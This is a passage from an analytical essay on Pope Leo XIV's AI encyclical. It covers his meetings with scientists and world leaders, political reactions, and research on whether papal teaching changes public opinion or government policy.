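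This message resembled the Geneva one, but Leo did say here that AI should "serve the dignity of every person" and strengthen the bonds of the human family. He again asked for no particular rule, and neither report mentions an agreement at the end of the conference.

#### The scientists' audience

The meeting on 30 October came closest to the dialogue Parolin had offered. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised it with the Future of Life Institute. Members of the Vatican's AI commission met scientists including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT, who have both warned for years about losing control of advanced AI. Leo thanked them for their concerns and proposals, then offered five considerations of his own. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists them.

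He told them that the future of AI is not predetermined, that machines are tools and not persons, that people must never delegate certain decisions, and that technology must serve the common good. Fifth, he said that the ethical principles are already fairly well known, but that the world lacks institutions able to apply them, "particularly effective international institutions".

The second and third points improve on earlier statements. Leo opposed giving AI systems legal personhood because it could leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". This argument is easier to defend than the encyclical's claims about what machines feel. If a hospital could blame a legally separate diagnostic program that owned nothing, an injured patient might win a lawsuit and receive no money. On delegation, Leo's examples of a person on a military target list and a person in a border control database are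 far more specific than Parolin's "critical areas".

The fifth point restates a need that the UN's Global Dialogue had left unmet. Leo did not say whether he wanted a new organisation or stronger powers for an existing one. At this audience, he also appealed to governments about autonomous weapons. Three weeks later, they failed to agree on a treaty. Any one of them could block it, so the failure does not show that Leo persuaded nobody, but he did not persuade the governments that mattered most.

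On 2 December he received participants in the World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates, which was separate from the July assembly. The programme listed Lech Wałęsa of Poland, Óscar Arias of Costa Rica and José Ramos-Horta, the president of Timor-Leste. Leo encouraged the participants to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace", according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* (2026). The day before, Joseph Gerson of the International Peace Bureau had called the encyclical perhaps "the most valuable warning and appeal" on the subject.

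### How political and technology leaders responded

US Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic and a supporter of AI development, predicted on 19 May that the encyclical would have "some influence" (Colsy, 2026, *Vance says Pope Leo's AI encyclical will be 'very important'*). A week later he told NBC News that he had read "bits and pieces" of it and that it "sounds very profound".

Vance was especially pleased with the encyclical's treatment of just war theory, the Catholic tradition that sets conditions for a morally justified war. He said that new technologies mean "you have to update 'just war' doctrine". But Leo had written that the theory "is now outdated" and that humanity has better tools, such as dialogue and diplomacy. In April, Vance had invoked the same theory in connection with the Iran war, which Leo opposed (Scanlon, 2026, *Vance says Pope Leo’s new encyclical ‘sounds very profound’*).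 Vance therefore welcomed the passage as an update he could support, even though it makes his own argument harder to defend.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, telephoned Leo on 29 May. According to CP24's *PM Carney discussed artificial intelligence with Pope Leo* (2026), Carney's office said they had discussed the need for AI to serve people and to protect the individual first, and that Canada wanted to lead internationally on responsible AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Telephone conversation of the Holy Father with the Prime Minister of Canada* (2026) says they discussed an ethical and "human-centred approach", along with peace in the Middle East and Ukraine. It does not mention regulation, and the lines CP24 quoted from Carney's office announced no new law.

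Other leaders were friendly and equally non-committal. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, read two paragraphs of the encyclical aloud at a press conference, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, planned to read it on his summer holiday, National Catholic Reporter reports. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in August that the encyclical "lays a strong foundation for the work that needs to be done".

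Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, made the most practical use of it. After meeting Leo that summer, he wrote to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, asking how they intended to align their technology with the encyclical. The companies can ignore the letter, because one member of Congress cannot compel an answer. The question is also too easy to answer, since any of them could reply that it already respects human dignity. Khanna would learn more by asking whether applicants rejected by the companies' hiring software can get a person to reconsider.

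Leo also faced hostile reactions. Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, the maker of the Maven targeting system, said Leo's calls for regulation made him act as a "Chinese communist agent". The remark does not address anything in the encyclical. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, agreed that AI must serve human dignity but asked what would stop governments from using their new powers to "censor, surveil, and control citizens". His question deserves an answer, and the independent oversight Petrini requested is part of one.

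#### Has it changed any laws?

There is some evidence that the encyclical has influenced discussions about law, but not yet that it has influenced a law itself. *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) reports that Catholic policy experts said in June that the encyclical was coming up in conversations in Congress and state legislatures about children's online safety and worker protections. These experts are well placed to know, but they also have reason to be optimistic because they lobby for the Church's positions. Elham Tabassi, who directs the Brookings Institution's AI initiative, did not expect the encyclical to drive legislation, though she thought it could influence important conversations.

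Tabassi's forecast has held up so far. It would look wrong if a legislature adopted a rule from the encyclical that it had previously rejected, and the sponsors or the legislators who cast the deciding votes credited Leo. Quoting Leo in a speech would be much weaker evidence against the forecast, because politicians often quote popes to support what they already intended to do.

### What *Laudato Si'* did to public opinion

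The best comparison is *Laudato Si'*, the encyclical on the environment that Pope Francis published in June 2015. Like Leo, he addressed everyone and asked for action on a problem with a large technical component. US researchers had surveys ready, so they could measure the response.

For *The Francis Effect* (2015), Edward Maibach and colleagues surveyed a national sample of Americans in the spring and again in the autumn, after Francis had visited the country. In the second survey, 17% of Americans and 35% of Catholics said his position had influenced their views on global warming. Concern had also risen, more among Catholics than among the public as a whole. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds. The study also had no comparison group that had not heard of Francis, so other climate news may account for some of the increase.

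Nan Li and colleagues (2016) reached a less encouraging result in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*. They surveyed about 2,750 American adults by telephone, roughly half shortly before the encyclical appeared and half shortly after, with extra Catholics in the sample. Fewer than a quarter had heard of it, and those who had were no more concerned about climate change overall. Knowing about the encyclical was associated with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also gave Francis less credibility on the subject. Many seem to have resolved the conflict between their church and their politics by deciding that the pope was not an expert on climate change.

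This is a sign of polarisation, but it does not prove that the encyclical caused it. People who follow the news closely are more likely to hear of an encyclical, and they also tend to hold more partisan views. Asheley Landrum and colleagues (2017) partly addressed this problem in *Processing the papal encyclical through perceptual filters* by interviewing the same people before and after publication. Among those aware of the encyclical, political ideology still affected how credible they found Francis on climate change, which in turn affected whether they accepted his message. More hopefully, in some comparisons, non-Catholics who knew about the encyclical trusted him more than non-Catholics who did not.

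In *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change*, Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2017) randomly chose some of about 1,200 American adults to see a photograph of Francis before answering questions on the climate. Those who saw it were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue. Because they were chosen at random, the difference can be attributed to the photograph. But the researchers measured it within minutes, so they couldn't tell whether it lasted, and people who see climate change as a moral issue may still not support a policy such as a fuel tax.

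The two results are compatible. A photograph reminds people of a man many like, whereas news of the encyclical probably reached conservatives along with commentators' arguments that he was wrong.

#### When popes have changed behaviour

Evidence from other subjects suggests that the effect of a papal statement depends heavily on its setting. In 1968 Paul VI reaffirmed the ban on artificial contraception in the encyclical *Humanae Vitae*. Charles Westoff and Larry Bumpass (1973) found in *The Revolution in Birth Control Practices of U.S. Roman Catholics* that by 1970 about two-thirds of Catholic women were using methods the Church forbade. Most of these women did not obey the pope, even though they belonged to his Church and he claimed full authority on the subject.

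A visit by John Paul II to Brazil in October 1991 had a larger effect. Vittorio Bassi and Imran Rasul (2017), in *Persuasion*, compared answers to a national health survey that happened to be under way in the weeks before, during and after the visit. The pope spoke about family life and contraception, and afterwards the share of women who intended to use contraception fell by more than 40%. Births rose by about 1.6% nine months later, mainly because some women had children earlier rather than having more children.

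Brazil was overwhelmingly Catholic and the papal visit dominated the news. A greeting read to a trade fair in Geneva therefore could not plausibly have a similar effect, although a papal tour in which Leo spoke about AI every day might.

Ordinary Catholics also hear much of what a pope teaches through their bishops and priests, if they hear it at all. In *U.S. Catholic bishops' silence and denialism on climate change*, Sabrina Danielsen and colleagues (2021) examined more than 12,000 columns that US bishops published between 2014 and 2019, and found that only 93 mentioned climate change. The response to *Laudato Si'* may therefore have been weak partly because few people passed it on. The guidelines for dioceses that Czerny hopes to propose could influence Catholic opinion on AI more than another papal speech would.

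### Would opinion on AI be different?

No published 2026 poll appears to measure whether Leo has changed anyone's view of AI. The evidence so far is online reactions. Fortune (2026) describes a video about "disarming" AI from an Instagram account with more than three million followers, captioned "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)". Another popular post credited Leo with saying that AI is an affront to God. He had written that technology is not in itself hostile to humanity, so the post may have drawn attention to him without conveying his argument. Leo was also the first pope to present an encyclical in person, according to National Catholic Reporter (2026), which probably helped it reach people who would never read the text.

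The main reason to expect a better result than in 2015 is that AI has divided Americans less by party. When Francis wrote about the climate, Republicans and Democrats had disagreed about it for years. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. A conservative Catholic who worries about how chatbots affect children can therefore agree with the pope without going against their political identity.

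Leo also began with a good reputation. Gallup found in the summer of 2025 that 57% of Americans viewed him favourably and 11% unfavourably. Since then he has opposed the Iran war and Trump has criticised him for it, so conservatives may now be less inclined to listen to him on other subjects.

AI could become a partisan issue too. On 14 September Trump wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. If Republican voters come to see regulation as an attack on Trump, the pattern Li and colleagues found could easily recur. Posts like the one with the caption about a "woke pope" might contribute, because sharing the pope's message as a victory for one side makes it harder for the other side to accept.

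Even if AI stays out of party politics, Leo has less room to increase general worry because half the public was already concerned before the encyclical. He could still change which problems people care about or how strongly they want something done, and researchers should measure those effects. A simple experiment would show two groups the same proposal, such as a right to have a person review an automated decision, and tell only one group that Leo supports it. If his endorsement raised support among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans, it would both help and hurt legislators who want both parties' votes.

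The climate studies are also almost entirely American. They provide little evidence about the Philippines or Brazil, where Catholics are a much larger share of the population and party loyalties are different.

### Influence through governments

A pope can also try to influence the comparatively few people who make decisions, and the Holy See has had some success with this. In 1978 Argentina and Chile nearly went to war over islands in the Beagle Channel. Both governments accepted John Paul II as mediator, and they signed a treaty at the Vatican in 1984. In 2014 Francis wrote to Barack Obama and Raúl Castro and hosted talks between their delegations. Both leaders thanked him when they announced that they would restore diplomatic relations.

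In both cases, two governments wanted an agreement and needed a mediator they could trust. AI hasn't yet produced many situations like that. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, were arranging AI talks directly in September, according to a headline in The Express Tribune. Mediation would become more useful if those talks collapsed, although the Holy See's lack of formal diplomatic relations with Beijing would be an obstacle.

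Campaigning for a treaty is a different kind of diplomacy, with a more mixed record. The Holy See voted for the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017 and ratified it on the first day it could, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Supporters argue that the treaty makes the weapons less acceptable, but it has not removed any. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also fail to remove any if governments negotiate it without the main producers.

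*Laudato Si'* shows how hard it is to assign credit even when diplomacy succeeds. Francis wanted to publish it before the Paris climate conference of December 2015, where nearly every country adopted an agreement. But the United States and China had announced a joint position on emissions in November 2014, seven months before the encyclical, and that probably mattered more. Francis may have made it easier for some governments to accept the agreement without determining its terms.

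Leo seems more likely to affect AI policy through governments and legislators than by changing public opinion. The research gives little reason to expect an encyclical to persuade many people who disagree with it, and much of the public is already worried about AI. Many governments, however, lack a reason to act before their competitors do. The Holy See can bring together people who would not otherwise meet, as it did with nuclear experts and AI company staff in July and with scientists in October, though it cannot supply money or computing power.

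Public opinion still matters to this work, because elected politicians are more likely to listen to a pope when their voters agree with him. He probably has the best chance of influencing a modest bill in a country where the parties have not yet taken sides. A legislator there could propose the right to contest an automated decision, taken from paragraph 164 of the encyclical, and ask the local bishops to support it. Employers might still defeat the bill, but many voters want this right and few associate it with one party.
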